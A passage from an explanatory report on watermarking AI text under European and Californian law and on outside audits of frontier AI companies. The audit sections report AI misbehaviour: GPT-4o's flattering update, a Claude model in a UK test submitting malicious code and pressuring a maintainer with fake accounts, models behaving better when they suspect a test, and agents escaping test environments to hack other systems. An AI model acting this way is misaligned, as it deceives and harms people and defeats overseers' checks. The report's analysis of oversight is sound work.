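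OpenAI also found that the watermark did not measurably change its latest model's benchmark scores, and earlier tests in ChatGPT showed no change in how often users gave a thumbs-down. A loss of quality therefore doesn't explain why OpenAI leaves the watermark off in the rest of the world. OpenAI says that starting in one region gives it "room to learn from real-world use and feedback". That may be true, but it had already been studying text watermarks for four years.

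By contrast, Claude models that Anthropic has launched since 2 August 2026 watermark their text worldwide using a version of SynthID-Text, and older models are due to follow. The company says it marks text everywhere because it doesn't yet have a durable way to limit the watermark to one region, so the worldwide rollout isn't clear evidence of greater enthusiasm for watermarking. Google still marks Gemini's text and has released its watermarking software for others to use, according to InfoQ (2026).

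New Claude models mark their text and ChatGPT does not, so since August Americans have had roughly the choice that OpenAI described to its users in 2023. Some Claude users cancelled their subscriptions over the watermark, according to a Business Insider report linked in Techdirt's *The EU Wanted A Deepfake Detector. It Got An AI Scarlet Letter* (2026). A few cancellations are weak evidence, since people who leave in protest sometimes come back. Anthropic's American subscriber numbers from before and after August would be a much better guide than OpenAI's survey to what OpenAI stood to lose.

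The European law changed what OpenAI did, even though the technical problems the company had cited in 2024 remained. This alone does not prove that money had been the obstacle, because companies must obey a law even if their doubts are sincere. But together with Aaronson's account, the survey and OpenAI's willingness to mark images, it makes fear of losing customers the most likely main reason for the delay. The technical doubts were real, and probably made the delay easier to defend.

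### Europe's mandate covers text

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that provide generative AI to mark its text, images, audio and video so that software can recognise them. The marks must be "effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as this is technically feasible" (quoted in Verfassungsblog, 2026). A company can therefore argue that a text watermark able to survive heavy rewriting isn't feasible yet.

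In June, the European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026) announced a code of practice that sets out how to comply with the marking duty. Independent academic experts wrote it with more than 100 companies and other groups. Signing is voluntary, but once the Commission approves the code, regulators will presume that a company following it complies. About 190 organisations had signed by August, and OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft had all agreed to the rules. The code doesn't require watermarks in code snippets or in answers shorter than 200 tokens, which are the hardest texts to mark.

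The EU AI Act's duty to mark AI-generated content took effect on 2 August 2026. A late amendment gave systems already on the market until 2 December (Ball, 2026, *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark*). Breaches can be fined up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover (whyaiman, *EU AI Act Transparency Obligations Now In Force*). Regulators have had only days to act against the older systems, so it is too soon to judge how strictly they will enforce the duty. OpenAI and Anthropic both announced their watermarks before the December deadline, which suggests that a credible threat of fines was enough to make them start.

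The law largely solves the problem of going first, because a European customer who dislikes marked text can't escape it by moving from ChatGPT to another large company's chatbot. But its rules are awkward in places. The Act exempts text that a model has only proofread, but *Claude watermark marks more than the EU AI Act asks* (Stan, 2026) points out that Claude's watermark can still show up in such text. Anthropic replies that a light edit usually leaves too few of Claude's words to detect. Separate rules cover the hidden mark and the visible label for readers, so a publisher can sometimes run a fully AI-written article without a label.

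### California's leaves it out

California's AI Transparency Act requires AI providers that are accessible in the state and have at least a million users to offer tools for checking whether images, video or audio came from their systems. The act does not cover text. Aaronson had hoped that California would make every company watermark its text, so that none would have to fear going first, and he writes that legislators exempted text "for some reason".

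The law has produced detection tools. Indicator's *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools* describes journalists' tests of image and video tools from thirteen companies and concludes that the tools need work. OpenAI lets anyone check an image or audio file on its website, but its American users still get unmarked text.

### Who can read the marks

Europe has watermarked AI text that most people cannot check. OpenAI lets only approved researchers and similar institutions use its text detector, citing "the risk of missed watermarks and false positives". Anthropic's detector is in private preview for eligible organisations and some businesses. After Anthropic's announcement in August, Aaronson expected anyone to be able to check a text for Claude's watermark. By December he was "gratified" that the law had passed but "disappointed" that the public still had no effective tools,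 according to Byrne (2026), in *Despite the EU AI Act’s watermarking rule, AI firms struggle to recognise*.

The companies have a fair argument for being cautious about releasing a detector. A public detector with a false alarm rate of 1 per cent would soon lead to wrongful accusations, and people who wanted to hide their use of AI could keep editing a text until the detector found nothing. But restricting access also protects the companies' customers from exposure, so it is hard to tell how much of the caution is commercial.

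It also means outsiders have to trust the companies. ArentFox Schiff's *AI Is Watermarking Its Own Words* points out that only the company that holds the key can test for its watermark, and that nobody can independently confirm the result. OpenAI has begun working with researchers at Cornell, ETH Zurich and a Slovak institute, who may be able to measure its watermark's error rates. Most teachers in the EU still have to rely on their own judgement or on classifiers such as Pangram, even when an essay carries a watermark.

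## Outside audits of frontier AI companies

Most of what the public knows about the dangers of the most capable AI models comes from the companies that sell them. A company might test whether a new model could help someone make a biological weapon or break into computers, then publish a summary called a system card. A third-party audit would check those tests, along with the company's safeguards and decisions. Hardly any such audits have taken place. Companies could lose money from an audit, but they can also argue, with some justification, that many tests of AI models are too weak to base one on.

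### What an auditor would check

In January 2026, *Frontier AI Auditing* set out a plan for outside audits of frontier AI companies. Miles Brundage of AVERI, an institute that promotes AI audits, wrote it with 47 co-authors. Several of them work for organisations that test AI models or insure against AI risks, so they could earn money if audits spread.

Under the plan, an auditor would check whether a company's safety claims are true and whether its practices comply with the law, its own policies and the best practice in the industry. The audit would cover criminal misuse of models, unintended harmful behavior by models, theft of models or data, and harm from how people relate to chatbots, such as emotional dependence.

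A company's own tests usually cover one model. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole company, because a true finding about one model can be misleading. The company may guard its public chatbot well while its staff use a more capable model with fewer safeguards. It may enable a new tool after testing ends. A model that refuses a harmful request may still carry it out if someone splits the work into innocent-looking pieces. A thief who copies a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, can run it without any of the company's safeguards.

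In-house testers usually know the model better than outsiders do, and they have more computing power. But they work for managers who want to release the model, and may be pressured to approve it early. Outside testers from the British and American governments have already found safety problems in new models, which the developers then fixed before release.

### Four levels of assurance

Some audits justify more confidence than others, so Brundage and colleagues propose four levels. The costs in the table are their own loose estimates.

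| Level | Length | Access | Cost | What auditors could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model, with safety filters on or off; some internal documents | $300,000 to $600,000 | Deliberate concealment; gaps between documents and practice |
| 2. Moderate | Months | A partial view of the model's workings; test logs; records of computing use; staff interviews | $1 million or more | Secret training runs; sophisticated fraud |
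| 3. High | Several years | Everything, including weights and training data | Several million dollars a year | Collusion; tampering with the monitoring |
| 4. Very high | Continuous | Everything, plus surprise inspections and checks on the hardware | Several million dollars a year | Methods of cheating that nobody has thought of |

At level 1, auditors mostly take the company's word for anything they cannot test. At level 2, they rerun some of the company's tests and confirm that customers are getting the model the auditors examined. Engineering colleges in Gujarat similarly repeated pollution auditors' measurements, a step the state's regulator later dropped. From level 3 up, someone other than the company must pay the auditor. Level 4 is for situations such as a treaty between the United States and China, where each side would expect the other to cheat.

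Brundage and colleagues recommended level 1 for every frontier AI company and level 2 soon for the most advanced ones. They expected level 2 to be feasible by mid-2026 and level 3 no earlier than 2027. They count a review by METR, a non-profit that tests what AI models can do on their own, among the first level 1 audits. METR examined Anthropic's report on whether its models might sabotage people's work. It also read the uncut version of a safety document, so it could tell the public whether the cuts were reasonable.

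### How current practice compares

*Frontier AI Auditing* reports that outside evaluators of AI models rarely get more than a few weeks, and sometimes only days, and that most have no more access than an ordinary customer. Certifying an aircraft or a nuclear plant takes months. Companies have updated models during a test, which makes the earlier results useless, or allowed evaluators too few questions to finish. An AI company can also change a model the week after a test without telling the testers, whereas an aviation business that changes its operations may need to have its certificate amended.

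Participation is also voluntary. Companies and evaluators negotiate confidential contracts case by case, and some system cards do not name the evaluator. In early 2026, probably only a few hundred people outside the companies worked full time on evaluating frontier models. The evaluator METR had at most about 50 staff.

Older industries do not always set a good example. Boeing certified too much of its own work on the 737 MAX, and Enron's auditor earned more from consulting for Enron ($27 million) than from auditing it ($25 million). Strict rules also tended to follow disasters. The United States began requiring drug makers to get approval before selling a medicine only after one product killed more than 100 people in 1937. Aviation was a partial exception. Its leaders asked for federal safety rules in the 1920s because they thought air travel could not succeed commercially without them.

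The *AI Safety Index* (2026) reports grades that seven experts gave nine companies, based on evidence collected up to 3 June. Its publisher, the Future of Life Institute, is a non-profit that campaigns to reduce extreme risks from AI. For risk assessment, which includes outside testing, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind got the best grade, a C+. Meta got a D+, xAI a D- and the other four companies an F.

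The reviewers found that almost no company had obtained a truly independent review of its safety tests. Google DeepMind had "no formal audit". Both it and OpenAI offered to pay outside testers. Other companies revealed little about whether testers were free to publish. Only OpenAI disclosed when its outside testing took place relative to use by its own staff. Staff had been using the model widely for some time before any outsider finished checking the risks of that use.

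The institute relied mainly on what companies chose to publish, so a low grade may sometimes reflect secrecy rather than a lack of testing. The reviewers wrote that Anthropic had "no independent audit". METR had reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report, but not the whole company. Robert Trager, one of the reviewers, also co-wrote *Frontier AI Auditing*, so the two assessments are not entirely independent. Both are still consistent with what the companies disclose.

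### What companies could lose

Delaying a model's release can cost an AI company far more than the auditor's fee. If a new model would bring in an extra $5 million a day, an audit that delayed its release by 90 days would cost the company $450 million, hundreds of times the price of a level 2 audit. A company could avoid most of that delay by letting auditors in while it was still training the model, but AI companies are in a hurry. OpenAI executives called for faster testing of a model, which then went ahead without proper security checks, according to company emails seen by the New York Times and summarised in Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

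Auditors may also learn trade secrets, and an auditor that works for several companies might pass one company's secrets to another, perhaps unintentionally. A bad finding could frighten customers and investors or help someone who sues the company.

If only one company submits to a strict audit, it may lose customers to its rivals. OpenAI had the same worry about watermarking ChatGPT's text. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened earlier promises to pause development if their models became too dangerous, in some cases by making a pause depend on what competitors do. This is decent evidence that fear of falling behind affects their safety decisions. It also suggests that an audit would put each company at much less of a disadvantage if all of them had to have one.

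Audits could also bring in money. A hospital or government department may prefer a model checked by an outsider, and a careful company would benefit if audits exposed careless rivals. American anaesthetists welcomed compulsory monitoring partly because it lowered their insurance premiums. But a company that sells mostly to the public, or has not yet released a product, has less to gain from reassuring cautious buyers.

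### The flattering update to GPT-4o

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) documents one release decision unusually well. On 25 April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, after training it partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The new version flattered people, agreed with their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse.

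OpenAI's tests before the release mostly looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it, but some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI had no test for flattery among its release checks, and it released the update because users had responded well. Three days later it began to withdraw the update. It called the release the wrong decision and promised to let testers' doubts block future launches, even when the usage figures looked good.

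OpenAI trusted users' approval, which is reasonable evidence that a product works but also keeps subscribers paying. It set aside evidence that would have meant a delay. Both choices suited it commercially, though this does not prove that it put money before safety.

A level 1 audit would probably not have prevented the mistake, since evaluators mostly look at major new models and this was a routine update. An auditor who could read the testers' comments might at least have asked why OpenAI overruled them. OpenAI corrected the fault quickly because millions of people could see it, but those people would not have noticed if the model had become slightly more helpful to someone planning a cyberattack.

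### The dismissals at OpenAI

Auditors learn a lot from a company's employees, so it matters what those employees are free to say. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

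The three fired researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and said that talking to METR was the job. In a letter, they wrote that they feared the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety. The Associated Press gives both accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

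Both could be partly true. A researcher whose job includes working with an evaluator can still pass on something the company has good reason to protect. Without knowing what the three shared, outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI enforced a sensible rule or punished people for being frank. OpenAI's earlier record is also inconclusive. In June, reviewers for the Future of Life Institute noted that OpenAI was one of only two companies to have published a whistleblowing policy, but thought its treatment of employees had not always matched it.

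Whoever is right, other employees may now tell METR less, because anyone unsure what it is allowed to know has a strong reason to hold back. A level 2 audit depends on staff interviews. California's SB 53, an AI safety law, protects certain safety staff who report serious dangers to the authorities or to managers, but it does not cover reports to outside evaluators. A company and its evaluator could reduce the problem by agreeing in writing what employees may share. Brundage and colleagues recommend such agreements, with a quick way to settle disputes over access.

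### Whether the tests are good enough

Researchers tested technology-assisted review (TAR) on documents that experts had already judged, so they could count its mistakes. Nobody has a similar set of known answers for the dangers of a new AI model. If a test finds that a model can't help with a cyberattack, the model may be safe, or the test may have been too easy to pass. Few AI evaluations have therefore been validated in the way TAR has, and a company could reasonably refuse to hold back a product over the result of an unproven test.

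The evidence for this objection is strong. *Frontier AI Auditing* lists many weaknesses in current tests. Models may have seen the test questions during training. Results depend on the skill of the people trying to provoke bad behaviour, and evaluators disagree about what counts as dangerous. Even if auditors try 300 attacks and all of them fail, the true success rate could still be as high as about 1 per cent, and a determined attacker can try thousands of times and learn from each failure.

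The results of outside audits are harder to interpret when models can recognise tests. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, was testing Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 when the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute later replayed the scenario with other models (*Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, 2026). Newer Claude models attacked less often but said more often that they were being tested. They may be safer, or they may only behave better when they suspect a test.

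An audit can greatly underestimate how often a model misbehaves if the model recognises when it is being tested. If a model would misbehave in 2 per cent of real tasks, but recognises nine out of ten tests and behaves perfectly in those, an auditor running 1,000 tests would see about two failures instead of 20.

Companies could do more to supply the missing evidence. The closest thing to validation is a trial in which some people attempt a dangerous task with a model's help and others attempt it without. Researchers could then check whether the usual tests had predicted the difference between the two groups. According to the Future of Life Institute, no company had run such a trial on the flagship models in its 2026 index. Outsiders would struggle to run one before release, because only the company has the model.

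Much of an audit doesn't depend on these tests. An auditor can establish whether a company ran the tests it described, whether customers are using the model it tested, whether managers followed their own rules for release and how many people could copy the weights. These are questions of fact, much like the pollution readings in Gujarat. Bad results are also more informative than good ones, because breaking through a safeguard proves that it can fail, while an unsuccessful attempt proves very little.

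The objection is therefore a good reason not to treat a passed test as proof that a model is safe, but it hardly justifies refusing a level 1 or level 2 audit, which would mostly show whether a company does what it claims.

### The case for limiting access

Companies have sensible reasons to be careful about which auditors they give access to their systems. At least two frontier AI companies have had research secrets stolen, according to *Frontier AI Auditing*. Stolen weights could give a criminal or a hostile government a powerful model with no safeguards. Privacy law restricts who may see some training data, and export controls may prevent foreign auditors from seeing certain information.

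Outside tests can also go wrong. The UK institute ran its July test with internet access and without the model's safeguards against hacking, though it reported no harm. But companies have had accidents in their own tests too. Anthropic has disclosed four cases in which Claude models got onto the internet from test environments and entered other organisations' systems without permission (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). These accidents are a reason for both companies and outside testers to use more secure test environments.

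Other industries have ways to share secrets safely. When one company considers buying another, a separate team may examine the confidential files in a sealed-off room and report only its conclusions. AI auditors could similarly work on an AI company's premises, using its computers. Anthropic and the UK institute have tried software that lets an evaluator test a model without either side seeing the other's secrets, but only on small models not in commercial use.

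These worries justify strict limits on who can see a model's weights, but they do not explain why a company would keep an evaluator's name secret. They also hardly apply to a level 1 audit, which needs neither the weights nor the training data.

### Who could require an audit

By December 2026 governments and insurers had introduced or proposed several ways to push companies towards outside checks. They differ mainly in who controls the auditor and whether a bad result has consequences for the company.

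| Measure | Who chooses and pays the auditor | What becomes public | After a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | The company | No duty to publish findings | The company's board should see that it fixes the problem |
| EU code of practice | The company | Summaries, in some cases | The European Commission may investigate |
| EU evaluation powers | The Commission | No general duty to publish results | Fines or limits on sales in the EU |
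| California's SB 53 | The company, if it wants an auditor | The company's safety policy and the role of any outside evaluators | No penalty for the result itself |
| Bills in Congress | A new federal regulator would oversee evaluations | Not yet settled | The government could block the model |
| Insurance | Usually the company | Nothing | A higher premium or no cover |

### The White House accord

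On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads or senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company promised to monitor its models, have an internal team check the monitoring, bring in an outside auditor and have a board committee oversee everything. The outside auditor must be "independent" and assess whether the controls "are operating as intended", according to the text quoted in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026).

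The accord originally had no deadlines, but the White House announced some on 3 December, as reported in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The companies, with SpaceX now listed in place of xAI, agreed to form their internal teams and hire an auditor by 31 December. By 31 January 2027, they would have minimum standards for their controls in place and "aim" to have a board committee review their compliance. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

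Oddly, each company must hire its auditor a month before it must have any standards for the auditor to check. An auditor free to act independently could use that month to help decide what to measure, but one that wants to keep the client might leave that decision to the company.

There is no penalty for missing a deadline. Duball reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". The news site Axios summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). A company that broke the promise would still suffer some embarrassment, and the published dates make a breach easier to notice. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, described the accord as a start, and its text leaves open turning the promises into law.

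A larger weakness is that the accord doesn't define an independent auditor. Avani Desai (2026) argues in *Schellman CEO* that two companies could keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. Desai runs a firm that sells AI audits and would benefit from stricter rules, but the point is correct. A company could hire a firm that helped design its controls, or limit the audit to controls it knows are working.

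Auditors would find it hard to stay independent even under good rules, because there are so few potential clients. Financial auditors often treat a client as a threat to their independence if it supplies more than 10 or 15 per cent of their fees. An auditor whose only clients were the six signatories would get about 17 per cent of its fees from each, if they paid equally. Brundage and colleagues suggest that insurers, a government-run fund or an industry levy could pay the auditors instead. They also want an official body to inspect AI auditors, as the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects financial ones.

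### European powers

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models itself, restrict their sale and fine their makers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*, 2026). A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined €600 million, a significant sum even compared with the cost of delaying a release. The AI Act also lets the Commission appoint independent experts as evaluators, so the company would not choose its own inspector.

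The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, which is separate from the one on marking AI content, provides for more routine checks. Companies that sign it must have outsiders evaluate their riskiest models, unless they cannot find anyone qualified. That exception could become a large loophole while there are so few evaluators. Signing is voluntary, and Meta had not signed by January 2026. The companies choose and pay the evaluators, report to the Commission, and publish summaries only where this would help to assess or reduce a serious risk.

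The Commission may soon use its new powers. In December Reuters cited a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, possibly that month, after both disclosed that AI agents had escaped from test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers argue that the AI Act's exemption for research covers such tests. If they are right, the Commission's powers would not fully cover the period before a model goes on sale, when outside scrutiny is already weakest.

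### State laws and Congress

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety policy that includes how they use outside evaluators. Their report on each new model must also state how far such evaluators were involved, but a company that used none can comply by saying so. The state can seek up to $1 million for each violation, such as making a false statement about a serious risk or breaking the published policy. A company that discovers a danger, reports it honestly and follows its policy faces no penalty, even if the policy is weak.

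The Future of Life Institute also lists New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 among state laws in force or due to take effect. *Frontier AI Auditing* noted in January that existing laws generally required companies to have a safety policy but set few standards for its contents. Under such a law, an auditor can check whether a company follows its policy, but a company whose policy promises little will pass easily.

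Three proposals in Congress would each create an AI regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous AI models, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). None would override stronger state laws.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company could release an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would let the government block a dangerous model but sets no binding safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside the companies and make developers liable for unintended harm their models cause to third parties. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

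Government evaluators would have no client to please, which would remove the main weakness of the White House accord. Brundage and colleagues doubt that governments could hire enough experts or keep up with the technology, and prefer private auditors under public supervision. The UK institute, with more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, shows that a government can build a capable team with enough funding. But none of the American proposals is law, and Duball reports that Trump opposes federal legislation and that Congress is deadlocked.

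Public bodies could also require an audit before they buy AI for work such as health care or defence, as Brundage and colleagues recommend. This would probably be easier to introduce than a general law, but it would not cover companies that sell nothing to the government.

### Lawsuits and insurance

Lawsuits against AI companies are becoming more common. OpenAI faces a class action over a breach of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, that involved OpenAI's own AI. In the prospectus for its share sale, Anthropic warned investors of "significant and unpredictable legal claims", as quoted by Duball. An audit could help a company show in court that it took reasonable care. But if the audit found a danger and the company released the model anyway, the report would help the plaintiffs, so the company's lawyers might prefer not to have an audit.

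Auditors could face lawsuits too. A company might sue over a report that drove its customers away, and most auditors are tiny compared with their clients. Auditors might therefore decline to audit the riskiest models, where an independent check would be most useful. Brundage and colleagues suggest limited legal protection for auditors who follow good practice in good faith, as long as it does not leave victims with nobody to sue.

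Insurers could ask for an audit before covering an AI company, much as some malpractice insurers gave anaesthetists a discount for using monitors. Some insurers now offer cover designed for AI, while others want to exclude AI from their ordinary policies, which often requires a regulator's permission. If a policy doesn't mention AI, it is unclear who would pay for an accident, and the insurer has less reason to ask how safe the model is. According to Desai, the accountants' body AICPA and the AI Underwriting Company have announced a joint service that combines an established security audit with technical tests of AI agents every three months. Insurers may eventually get from it the kind of record that anaesthetists' insurers had.

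An insurance discount alone is unlikely to change how a frontier AI company releases its models. If an insurer took 20 per cent off a $10 million premium, the $2 million saved would pay for a level 2 audit but not for one day's delay at $5 million a day. Insurers also set prices from past claims, and there are none for the worst accidents AI might cause. Brundage and colleagues expect insurance to work best for ordinary losses among businesses that use AI, such as an agent deleting a customer's files. Those businesses could then press AI companies to have their models audited.
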